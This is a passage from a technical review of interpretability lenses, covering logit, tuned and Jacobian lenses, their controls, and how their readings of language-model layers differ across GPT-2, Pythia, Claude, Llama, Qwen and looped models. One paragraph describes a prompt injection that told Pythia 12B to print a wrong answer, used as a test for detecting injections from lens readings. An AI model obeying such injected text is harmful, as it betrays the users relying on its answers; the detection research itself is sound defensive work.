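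This is some reassurance that the lens doesn't invent answers. However, the agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each method finds the answer at all. If the lens never found it and Patchscopes found it on 24.4% of steps, the two methods would agree on the other 75.6%, and the lens alone would find it on 0.0%. Those are exactly the figures for the middle layers. Li and colleagues' results make this a real possibility, because the answer's probability usually stayed low until late in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, for most question sets, more than 80% of the rise in probability came in the last 13% of the layers.

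The same goes for the tuned lens. Two decoders that each find the answer on 1% of steps agree on at least 98% of steps, even if they never find it on the same one. Li and colleagues also fitted their tuned lens on only 30 examples. Belrose and colleagues start the fitting from a map that leaves the state unchanged, so their tuned lens begins identical to the logit lens. If Li and colleagues did the same, 30 examples may not have changed it much.

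Patchscopes is also an imperfect reference. Barez and colleagues note that copying a state into another prompt can put the model in a condition that never occurred in training, which distorts the result. The layers after the insertion also keep processing the state, so the model might compute an answer that the copied state did not yet contain. This could explain some of the steps on which only Patchscopes found the answer.

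Two lenses can agree perfectly on whether a token has more than 30% of the probability and still rank it very differently. At most three tokens can each have more than 30%, so a token that passes this test must be in the top three, but one that fails could have any rank. Suppose one lens gives a token the ranks 8,000, 400, 12, 1 and 1 over five layers, and another gives it 20, 15, 9, 1 and 1. If both give it a probability above 0.3 from layer 4 onwards and below 0.3 before that, they agree at every layer. Yet the token climbs thousands of places in the first profile and starts near the top in the second. The test also checks only the token for the correct answer, not the order of the rest of the vocabulary. Validating a rank profile would require comparing the ranks themselves, over many tokens, with those from a method that doesn't share the lens's assumptions.

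### Controls

A frequency-only baseline is the easiest control to run. It ranks tokens by how often they occur in text similar to the prompts and uses that same ranking for every prompt. The baseline and the lens can then be compared on the same summary, such as median rank or top-10 share. A layer that does no better than the baseline gives no evidence of progress towards the answer. If the target is the model's final choice, the model's own average output is a better source of frequencies than a corpus, because models choose very common tokens more often than those tokens occur in text. In Gupta and colleagues' figures for Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens make up 33% of the final choices but about a quarter of the text.

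Frequency is only one source of bias. Shuffled contexts control for the others by comparing the target token's rank on its own prompt with its ranks in the hidden states of other prompts at the same layer. With 200 stored prompts, each target gets 199 such ranks without another run of the model. If the prompts all share a format, such as a question followed by four options, the comparison isolates the content of the question. With unrelated texts, the target may rank better on its own prompt merely because of the format.

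Researchers who train classifiers on hidden states use a similar control. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, they also train the classifier on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A classifier that scores 90% on the real labels and 75% on the random ones has learned much less from the representation than its 90% accuracy suggests. The plain logit lens isn't trained, so it can't memorise labels, but it needs a baseline for the same reason.

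A matched control token shows how specific a reading is. Ni and Zou drew each control country from another fact of the same category, made sure it appeared nowhere in the conversation, and dropped any tokens that the two names shared. A good control should also be about as common as the target and split into tokens in the same way. A mention of "Rome" might make "Italy" readable by association even if the model gives the suggestion no weight, so Ni and Zou also included baseline conversations in which a participant said only that it had briefly considered Rome.

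Invented readings for *Paris*, on prompts that ask for the capital of France, show what each comparison adds. Suppose *Paris* is the 2,500th most common token.

| Layer | *Paris*, own prompts | *Paris*, unrelated prompts | *Rome*, own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 320 | 340 |
| 15 | 40 | 310 | 45 |
| 25 | 2 | 330 | 60 |

At layer 5, *Paris* ranks far above its place in the frequency list. It ranks almost as high on unrelated prompts, so this apparent early progress has nothing to do with France. By layer 15 the prompt clearly improves the rank of *Paris*, but it improves the rank of *Rome* just as much, so the state may indicate a capital city without indicating which one. Only at layer 25 do the readings favour *Paris* in particular.

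Reading the top tokens themselves, on all the prompts rather than a few good examples, can also reveal a misleading profile. In the forum study of GPT-2, an altered version of a fitted lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. The study's author then looked at the top tokens and found only nine different ones across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Reporting the number of distinct top tokens at each layer is easy and would have exposed the problem immediately.

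These controls guard against reading too much into a profile. A positive control, a case where the researcher knows the information is there, guards against the opposite error. Before settling on countries, Ni and Zou tried to read a model's own multiple-choice answer while a coordinator in the conversation told it to report a different letter. At the layer they had chosen in advance, the model's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Without that test, they might have taken the same reading in their main experiment as proof that the model's own answer had changed.

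## Lenses fitted to each layer, and how they change the profile

The logit lens sets $U_\ell$, everything the remaining layers would add, to zero. Lenses developed later use an estimate of $U_\ell$ instead, usually fitted separately for each layer. The estimate can correct for offsets and drift, but part of the resulting profile comes from the fit rather than from the hidden state.

### What goes in place of the skipped layers

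The fix that nostalgebraist tried on the GPT-Neo models keeps the last block and skips only the ones before it. Belrose and colleagues give the formula, which in this notation is

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_{L-1}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Passing an earlier layer's state through the model's last block before decoding needs no fitting, but the block then receives a state unlike those it received in training. The method helped only partly, since GPT-Neo-2.7B still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

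Another option is to add a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned for each layer and the same for every input:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant stands for whatever the later layers add on average. The tuned lens also multiplies the state by a learned square matrix, which can undo a change of direction:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, $\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct token, so training doesn't reward the lens for predicting correct tokens that the model itself would miss. Training leaves the unembedding unchanged. In the largest GPT-2, each layer's $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for that layer would have about 80 million. Belrose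 and colleagues found that new unembeddings took much longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from a group at Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how the final states respond to a small change in an earlier one. Their matrix is an average of derivatives:

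$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the hidden state, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much entry $i$ of the final state changes per unit change in entry $j$ of the hidden state. On a single prompt, this derivative would reflect how the model uses a concept in that particular context. Averaging over positions and many prompts is meant to leave a state's general tendency to make the model say a given word, now or later.

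Setting $J_\ell = I$, the identity matrix, returns the logit lens. At a single position, $h_L = h_\ell + U_\ell$, so

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial U_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The logit lens is therefore the case in which the later layers would add the same thing whatever the state, and that thing is zero. At the last layer, $J_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity, and the final norm removes the multiple, so the two lenses agree there. (On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues actually took the derivative of the second-to-last layer's state, because including the last block sometimes made the readings noisier.)

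The earlier toy models, one with a constant offset of (0, 3) and one with a 90-degree rotation, show what each correction can do.

| Lens | Stand-in for $U_\ell$ | Undoes the offset | Undoes the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $0$ | no | no |
| Last block kept | $F_{L-1}(h_\ell)$ | yes | yes |
| Added constant | $b_\ell$ | yes | no |
| Tuned lens | $(A_\ell - I)h_\ell + b_\ell$ | yes | yes |
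| Jacobian lens | $(J_\ell - I)h_\ell$ | no | yes |

Keeping the last block works here only because both models undo their change in that block. The J-lens doesn't correct the offset because the last block subtracts the same (0, 3) from every state. The derivative of a constant is zero, so this subtraction doesn't affect $J_\ell$, and the reading of (2, 4) stays wrong.

Yan and colleagues show that if hidden states had a Gaussian distribution, $J_\ell$ would equal the slope in an ordinary linear regression that predicts the average later final state from the current state. The regression would also have an intercept, which the J-lens leaves out. Real states aren't Gaussian, and the later layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were largest in the early layers, which may be why the J-lens gives poor readings there.

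That result assumes that the final states depend on a single hidden state, but in a real model they also depend on other positions. A regression attributes to the hidden state the effects of anything correlated with it, while the derivative holds the other positions fixed. This is why Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as correlational and their own lens as causal.

### What the fitting costs

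Belrose and colleagues train a tuned lens for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training the maps for all layers takes under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

The standard J-lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 500 times less text. It needs no training, but each sequence requires one backward pass for every entry in the hidden state, or 4,096 passes in a model with 4,096 entries. Each pass covers all the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and that more text improved the result only modestly.

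Many users can skip the fitting because Belrose and colleagues have released tuned lenses for common models. Public Jacobian matrices also exist for some models. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used these in *U-Space*, a paper on measuring a model's uncertainty, and estimated the matrices for other models from generic, unlabelled prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried variants of the method, such as holding the attention pattern fixed or counting only effects on later positions, and the results changed little. Yan and colleagues report a larger gain from averaging over only the 10–20% of positions where the derivatives are largest. They found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, so the other positions mainly add noise.

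### What the tuned lens improves

The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its curves also vary less between models trained separately. On a small BLOOM model, it helped whether or not the last block was kept, so it can be combined with keeping that block. It removes most of the bias that the logit lens shows on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

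The lens is trained to match the model's output, so these gains show that the fit succeeded but not that the model has reached its prediction by that layer.

Belrose and colleagues also correlated each multiple-choice question's prediction depth in the finished Pythia 12B with how late in training the model learned it, a measure that isn't part of the training loss. Using 143 saved versions of the model, they counted a question as learned at the point after which its top answer no longer changed. If prediction depth measures difficulty, questions learned late should also settle in late layers.

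| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

With the tuned lens, how late a question is learned correlates positively with how late it settles on all eleven tasks, and the correlation is stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QNLI and QQP, the logit lens shows the opposite pattern, in which questions learned later tend to settle slightly earlier.

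The result supports the tuned lens, but difficulty may not be the only explanation. If a model early in its training and the tuned lens in early layers both favour the more common answer word, questions whose final answer is that word would settle early on both measures, however hard they were. Pythia 12B also scored only 53% on QNLI, where each question has two possible answers, so many of the answers it settled on there were probably guesses.

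Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the sequence of readings could reveal a prompt injection, which is text inserted to make a model ignore its instructions. In their test, the text told Pythia 12B to print a particular wrong answer. With the tuned lens, an outlier detector fitted only to normal prompts reached an AUROC of 1.00 on both BoolQ and SST-2, compared with 0.61 on each with the logit lens. But a detector that used the hidden states of one middle layer, without a lens, also reached 1.00 on both tasks, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine tasks.

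Each layer in a tuned profile has its own map, so a jump between neighbouring layers could come from the states or from the change of map. In the transfer tests on Pythia 12B, a map lost little accuracy on neighbouring layers, so the states are the more likely cause. Decoding both layers with the same map is an easy way to check.

### Three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some questions require a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out "spider" and then "8". Gurnee and colleagues used prompts like this to compare the three lenses. They give each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth.

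On one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unstated step was "Mars". The top-ranked tokens were:

| Lens | Top-ranked tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58%, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onward |

The tuned profile would suggest that the model reached its answer before 40% of its depth. The other two profiles show the model still using "Mars" well after that. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early clues about what kind of token will come next, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every layer. "Mars" appeared lower in the tuned ranking at some layers, so plotting its rank would show more than plotting only the top token.

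They then tested six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, counting a concept as recovered if it appeared among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations but large on the other four sets, which included arithmetic, rhyming verse and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on word associations and verse, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

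Counting a success at any layer favours lenses whose top tokens change with depth, because a lens that shows the output at every layer has fewer chances to show anything else. It is fair to penalise such a lens when the goal is to find intermediate concepts.

The order reversed when they measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every layer, while the J-lens had a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues count the J-lens's poor match as a strength, since they didn't design it to anticipate the output. Its missing constant may also raise the divergence, because nothing in the fit makes its average prediction match the model's.

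The tuned lens doesn't always decode the model's final answer at earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models a few worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. The lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance by the output, so at that early layer it must have been decoding something other than the model's eventual answer.

A J-lens profile can also show several steps of one computation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rank low through roughly the first third of the model and then rise together. They separate at around 71% of the depth, where 21 reaches rank 1, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching gave the same order, so the order isn't only an effect of the lens.

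The J-lens team ran all these comparisons itself, on models that outsiders can't inspect. The team has published its code and prompts, so others can repeat the tests on open models.

### Where the J-lens reads well

On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise before about 38% of the depth and mostly the next token after about 92%. Gurnee and colleagues chose these boundaries using several measurements. Below 38%, no tokens stand out clearly. Above it, a few do, and the top token often stays the same over neighbouring positions, as one would expect if it described the topic rather than the next word. In the last few layers, the top token persists less and next-token accuracy rises steeply.

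They sampled only 25 layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, so these limits are approximate. They also note that the sampling makes the changes look sharper than they are.

All these measurements use the J-lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack readable concepts or the lens fails to read them. In an experiment that didn't use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and placed the mixture in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the state changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model itself therefore does change at around that depth, but the early layers may still hold concepts in a form that the lens can't read.

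Even within the range, the J-lens covers only a small part of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 tokens' directions are meaningfully active at a time and account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

The J-lens also has a direction only for each single token, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". To handle longer words, they built a template lens, which averages the hidden states just before a given word and compares them with the averages for other words. For word $w$, with average state $\mu_w$, overall mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its direction is

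$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. This found "photosynthesis" as a whole word. But it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The two have in common that they learn from what the model says next, which makes it more likely that this kind of fitting causes the skipping.

### Whether early layers guess common tokens

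Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find that early layers rank common tokens highest. With the logit lens, most top-ranked tokens in early layers were outside the 1,000 most common.

The logit lens result doesn't refute the claim. Gupta and colleagues argue that this lens can't decode early states. Random readings would mostly fall outside the 1,000 most common tokens, because nearly the whole vocabulary does. But the tuned lens might be adding the common tokens itself rather than finding them in the model's early states.

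The Sonnet 4.5 comparison gives a reason to suspect this. In the first third of that model's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens's constant, its readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions in those layers therefore came from the constant alone.

In the first of two tests for this kind of problem, Gupta and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average at the output. The tuned lens matched the output closely, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. They took this to mean that the tuned lens doesn't artificially favour common tokens. But a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would match perfectly, so this test can't rule out the problem.

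They also retrained the lens on Pythia 6.9B while cutting the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in early layers. This is better evidence, because it shows the result doesn't require training to favour that token directly. It isn't decisive, because common tokens may have similar rows in the unembedding, in which case a constant that raises "of" and "and" could also raise "the".

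They also point out that every layer's lens has the same training loss, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. That would happen under either explanation, because training would push a lens toward the average output only where the layer's state contains little other usable information.

In Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's early readings depend on the hidden state to some extent. A lens that ignored the state would rank the same token first at every position, but about a tenth of the top-ranked tokens in the early layers were outside the 1,000 most common. Gurnee and colleagues say that the early tuned lens ignores its input, which looks too strong for this model.

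Neither of Gupta and colleagues' tests sets $b_\ell$ to zero in Pythia 6.9B and counts the common tokens again. Until someone does this, the claim that early layers guess common tokens remains unproven. If the common tokens disappeared, the preference for them would come from $b_\ell$ and not from a guess by the early layers. We could still learn something about the model from that preference, because $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average.

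### Whether the model uses what the lenses read

A lens could predict the output from features that the model itself doesn't use. To test the tuned lens for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to it. For any function $f$ from hidden states to a distribution, they define the influence of a direction $v$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v)))\big]$$

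where $r(h, v)$ replaces the part of $h$ along $v$ with its average value. Their method, causal basis extraction, finds the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed the same directions from the model's own states and measured the effect on its output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model was 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. However, this layer is three-quarters of the way through the model, and a good match is easier when few layers remain.

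In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way when the hidden state is altered. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's values along them with values from another text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log probabilities, giving likely tokens more weight. The similarity between these changes, called stimulus-response alignment, was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

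The tuned lens agrees less consistently with patching. When Gupta and colleagues copied states from sentiment questions into exam questions, the tuned lens correctly predicted where the type of answer would change in three models. In Llama 3 8B, it placed the change too late. Two kinds of invalid answer, "Neutral" and lowercase versions of the options, were taking up top places in the ranking.

These tests check the tuned lens as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the direction for a particular token does what its name suggests. For the spider prompt, they measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two amounts. If $V$ has the two directions as its columns and $V^+$ is its pseudoinverse, the new state is

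$$h' = h + V(\tilde{c} - c), \qquad c = V^+h$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is $c$ with its two entries swapped. The rest of the state stays the same. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

On 50 two-step questions, such swaps put the expected new answer first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the J-lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions. Removing the J-lens's direction for an intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much on two-step questions.

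The larger effects of removing J-lens directions are partly expected, since the lens is defined to choose directions by their average effect on the output. The swaps are stronger evidence, because nothing in that definition requires "ant" to lead to "6".

The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", so swapping it could have changed the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers' directions instead. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answers, by about 17 percentage points of depth, as expected if the model uses "spider" to compute the number of legs.

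They also estimated the direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging states from other prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. So the lens finds a small part of the state that strongly affects these answers, but not everything the model uses. In other tests, the model continued a Spanish passage in Spanish even after a swap replaced "Spanish" with "French".

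### A poor result on GPT-2

The forum study of GPT-2 found the opposite. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave the model's final choice a worse median rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The token ranked between 2nd and 44th with the logit lens but in the thousands with the J-lens until late in the model.

A coding error is possible but not the most likely explanation. Setting $J_\ell = I$ reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched direct measurements of small changes. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

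Leaving the start of each sequence out of the average improved the J-lens considerably. In early layers, excluding the first 16 positions lowered the mean of the median ranks from about 8,300 to 1,900, and excluding 32 lowered it to 400. The improvement hadn't levelled off at 32 positions, but the J-lens was still far behind. Huge activations at the first token are a plausible reason the exclusion helped, since derivatives there could distort the whole average. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from excluding early positions in Sonnet 4.5, so the best choice may differ between models.

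The J-lens's worse score on this measure is consistent with the Sonnet 4.5 results. The measure tests how well a lens predicts the next token, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at that in Sonnet 4.5 too. The plain logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less to correct.

The study's other measure is a more serious challenge. At layer 9, the study compared the probabilities that each lens gave to the next five tokens in the text. The J-lens's log probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower for all five tokens, making its probabilities roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. It ought to have an advantage here, because it averages effects on later positions.

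In GPT-2 medium, the deficit was about 5 nats for the nearest token and 7 for the others. These deficits are smaller than those in GPT-2 small at every distance, although the post says the gap widens in the larger model; it widens only with distance into the text.

Log probability is a harsh measure for a lens not fitted to give accurate probabilities. A few confident mistakes can make the average very low, and most upcoming tokens are common words rather than concepts the model is working with. Comparing the ranks of later content words with their ranks on unrelated prompts would be fairer. A test with known intermediate concepts would also be fairer, but the study doesn't include one.

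Small size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Ni and Zou found that the J-lens recovered an unstated country far more often than the logit lens did in a 4-billion-parameter model, but neither lens worked in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2 small is more than thirty times smaller than the 4-billion-parameter model, and much older. For now, the GPT-2 result is a good reason to test the J-lens on each new model before relying on it.

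### Which lens to use

The logit lens is the right choice for measuring how close a state already is to producing a token through the model's own output matrix. It needs no fitting, so it can't add information from a training sample.

The tuned lens is the best of the three for measuring how well a layer's state predicts the model's eventual output. Its early readings should be compared with those of a lens that uses only a constant and ignores the state. If the two perform equally well, the reading gives no information about the particular prompt. When an answer appears early in a tuned profile, the lens may be predicting it before the model has computed it.

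The J-lens is better suited to finding the intermediate concepts a model uses to reach an answer. The evidence comes mainly from large Claude models and from layers between about 38% and 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. On another model, a sensible first test is to take questions whose intermediate concept is known, swap that concept for another, and see whether the answer changes.

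## Testing the method on a different architecture

The logit lens runs on nearly any model with a residual stream and an output matrix, but the token rankings it returns are not always meaningful. On some well-known models, it failed at more than half of the layers. Researchers therefore have to find out which layers give meaningful rankings before interpreting a profile from a new model.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

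Belrose and colleagues judge that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, the model for which nostalgebraist developed it. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, they found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even when they kept the last block. Their example covers a single passage, so layer 21 is only a rough boundary, but they also measured a large bias in most of the model's layers, which is further evidence that the lens works poorly on this model. On the same passage, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens didn't.

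The architecture doesn't easily explain this failure. GPT-Neo's design is close to GPT-2's, with the same vocabulary, the same placement of the layer norms and one matrix shared between input and output. The main difference is that every second attention layer in GPT-Neo covers only nearby tokens, and it isn't obvious why that would make the states harder to decode. The weights learned in training probably matter too, so a model's design isn't enough to predict whether the lens will work.

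The lens failed in another way on BLOOM and OPT 125M, both from 2022. In more than half the layers, it often ranked the input token at that position first. After "The capital of France is", for example, the top-ranked token would be "is". In BLOOM 560M, the lens also gave the input token a very high probability in many places, so a high probability did not make a reading more reliable.

An echo is easier to misread than nonsense because its tokens are sensible words from the prompt, so a reader might conclude that the model is still processing its input. An echo can also look like a correct prediction. In "a very very old house", the input token at the first "very" is also the correct next token. The published examples come from small versions of both models, and larger versions may behave differently.

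### Llama, Qwen and other current models

Running the lens on newer models is mostly a software problem. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) describes a tool for this and includes an example heatmap in which the topic emerges in layers 5–15 and particular words in layers 20–30. Desai and colleagues ran the lens on Llama 3.1 with up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with up to 32 billion, after minor changes to handle differences in how the models arrange and name their normalization layers. However, the heatmap covers only one task, and Desai and colleagues measured speed and memory use, so neither result is evidence that the readings are right.

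Curth and colleagues offer a better comparison because they gave the same family puzzles to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Family words became readable around two-thirds of the way through the layers in all of them. The exact depth differed somewhat between model families but was consistent within each one. The words became readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen2.5, and in Pythia their probability didn't rise steadily. The test makes the lens look better because it counts any family word towards the total.

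The readable range may be no wider on more varied text. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B eight chat prompts and counted how often the lens's top token was the actual next token. The share never exceeded 9% between layers 8 and 40 of 64. Layer 40 is at 63% of the depth, just short of the two-thirds mark in the family puzzles. The answer letters that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tracked became readable at a similar depth in Qwen3-4B (69%), but earlier in Llama-3.1-8B (56%).

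There is less evidence on Gemma, Google's family of open models. Ni and Zou's results on unstated countries suggest that the lens can read some information from Gemma-4-E4B's states, but they fall far short of showing that the profile is reliable at every layer.

### Design features that could matter

In GPT-2 and most current models, each block normalises its input and adds its output to the unnormalised stream. In a post-norm model, the normalisation comes after the addition:

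$$\text{pre-norm: } h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)) \qquad \text{post-norm: } h_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens sets the remaining updates to zero. In a pre-norm model, this leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged. In a post-norm model, the later norms would still act on it, each with its own gain. Suppose each norm is an RMSNorm with a gain of 1.1 for one entry and 1 for the rest. After 20 of these norms with no updates, that entry is $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times larger relative to the others. Decoding $h_\ell$ directly leaves out this change, so "stopping the model early" could mean either applying the remaining norms or skipping them.

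That argument is based on the formulas. Belrose and colleagues left the post-norm OPT 350M out of their tests, and Curth and colleagues used only pre-norm models. Kao and colleagues recovered most of the input tokens from intermediate layers of BERT, a post-norm model, so post-norm doesn't make every reading fail. Some newer models normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. The stream is still a plain sum in these models, so the usual lens formula applies.

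A shared input and output matrix could explain the echoes. If token $i$ has row $w_i$ in the matrix, its embedding is also $w_i$. Leaving the final norm aside, the lens gives token $j$ this score on the untouched embedding:

$$z_j = w_j \cdot w_i, \qquad z_i = \|w_i\|^2$$

The token's own score is its squared length. When the rows have similar lengths and point in different directions, this is the highest score and the lens returns the input token. It isn't guaranteed, since a longer row can win. With $w_i = (1, 0)$ and $w_j = (3, 1)$, token $j$ scores 3 and token $i$ only 1. After the layers have added $u$ to the embedding, token $i$'s lead over token $j$ is

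$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot w_i + (w_i - w_j)\cdot u$$

The echo lasts until the second term outweighs the first. The design of a model with separate matrices does not give the input token this initial advantage.

*interpreting GPT* makes the same point about GPT-2, whose raw embeddings decode to the input token with near certainty. This echo of the input mostly disappears after GPT-2's first layer, but it persists in BLOOM and OPT 125M, which also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Sharing the matrix therefore makes an echo possible, and how long it lasts depends on what the early layers add.

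Some models multiply the embedding by a large constant, which might prolong an echo. Suppose the shared rows are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "sat", the input is "cat", and the early layers add (0, 3). The state is then (1, 3), and "sat" ranks first. If the model multiplies the input embedding by 10, the state is (10, 3), and "cat" stays first. But training could make the updates larger to match, so this effect is conjecture.

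A learned constant in the final norm pushes common tokens up the ranking, at least in GPT-2 small, where the effect has been measured. A bias added after the unembedding, which Desai and colleagues include in their formula, would also shift each token's logit by its own fixed amount.

The covariance and layer-deletion results for Pythia suggest that a model's last block sometimes functions differently from the others. In such a model, the next token's rank may improve suddenly at the last block on every prompt. If it does, the jump isn't good evidence of the layer at which the model reached a particular answer.

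Some models cap their logits with a function such as $c\tanh(z/c)$. This always increases with $z$, so it can't change the order of the tokens, but it can change their probabilities greatly. With $c = 30$, logits of 60 and 30 become about 28.9 and 22.8, and the gap shrinks from 30 to about 6. Rounding can still create ties in the ranks. Logits of 100 and 90 become 29.92 and 29.85, and bfloat16 stores both as 29.875. It's safer to compute ranks before applying the cap and probabilities after it.

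The comparisons between GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT can't isolate the effect of any of these features, because the models also differ in their training data and often in size. A cleaner test would be to train pairs of small models that differ in only one feature, such as whether they share the matrix, and compare their echo rates.

### Looped models

A looped model applies the same layers several times, so "the state after layer 10" can refer to several vectors. Wang and Reid treat each application as a separate virtual layer. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, for 192 virtual layers. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, runs two opening layers once, a core of four layers repeatedly, and two closing layers (the coda) once. With 16 repetitions it has $2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$ virtual layers. Ordinary recording code keeps only the last pass through each layer and raises no error,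 so it's worth counting the stored states.

The two models also differ in training. Ouro's training applies the output matrix at the end of every loop and rewards a good prediction there. Huginn's training does this only after the coda. Wang and Reid compared them with Qwen3.6-27B on the same eight prompts:

| Model | Where the lens reads | Top token is the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Layers 8–40 of 64 | At most 9% |
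| Ouro-2.6B | Inside a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro-2.6B | End of a loop | 64–71% |
| Huginn | Most of the repeated core | 15–25% |
| Huginn | Final coda state | 63% |

Even the best readings match only 63–71% of the time, so that is the ceiling against which to judge the others.

Ouro provides the clearest evidence here that training can determine where the lens works. On ordinary text, the lens's top token matches the model's final choice 92% of the time at the end of the third loop, but only 71% of the time 47 blocks later, one block before the end of the fourth loop. A profile over all 192 virtual layers would show four peaks rather than a steady rise. The prediction depth would usually fall in the last loop because the readings inside that loop are so poor. If it were measured only at loop ends, it would be three loops or fewer for 92% of tokens.

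Ouro also has a trained gate that determines when to stop looping. Wang and Reid cite it as support for their finding that the prediction is mostly complete by the third loop, but the support is fairly weak because the gate assigns a probability of 0.49 to stopping only after the fourth loop.

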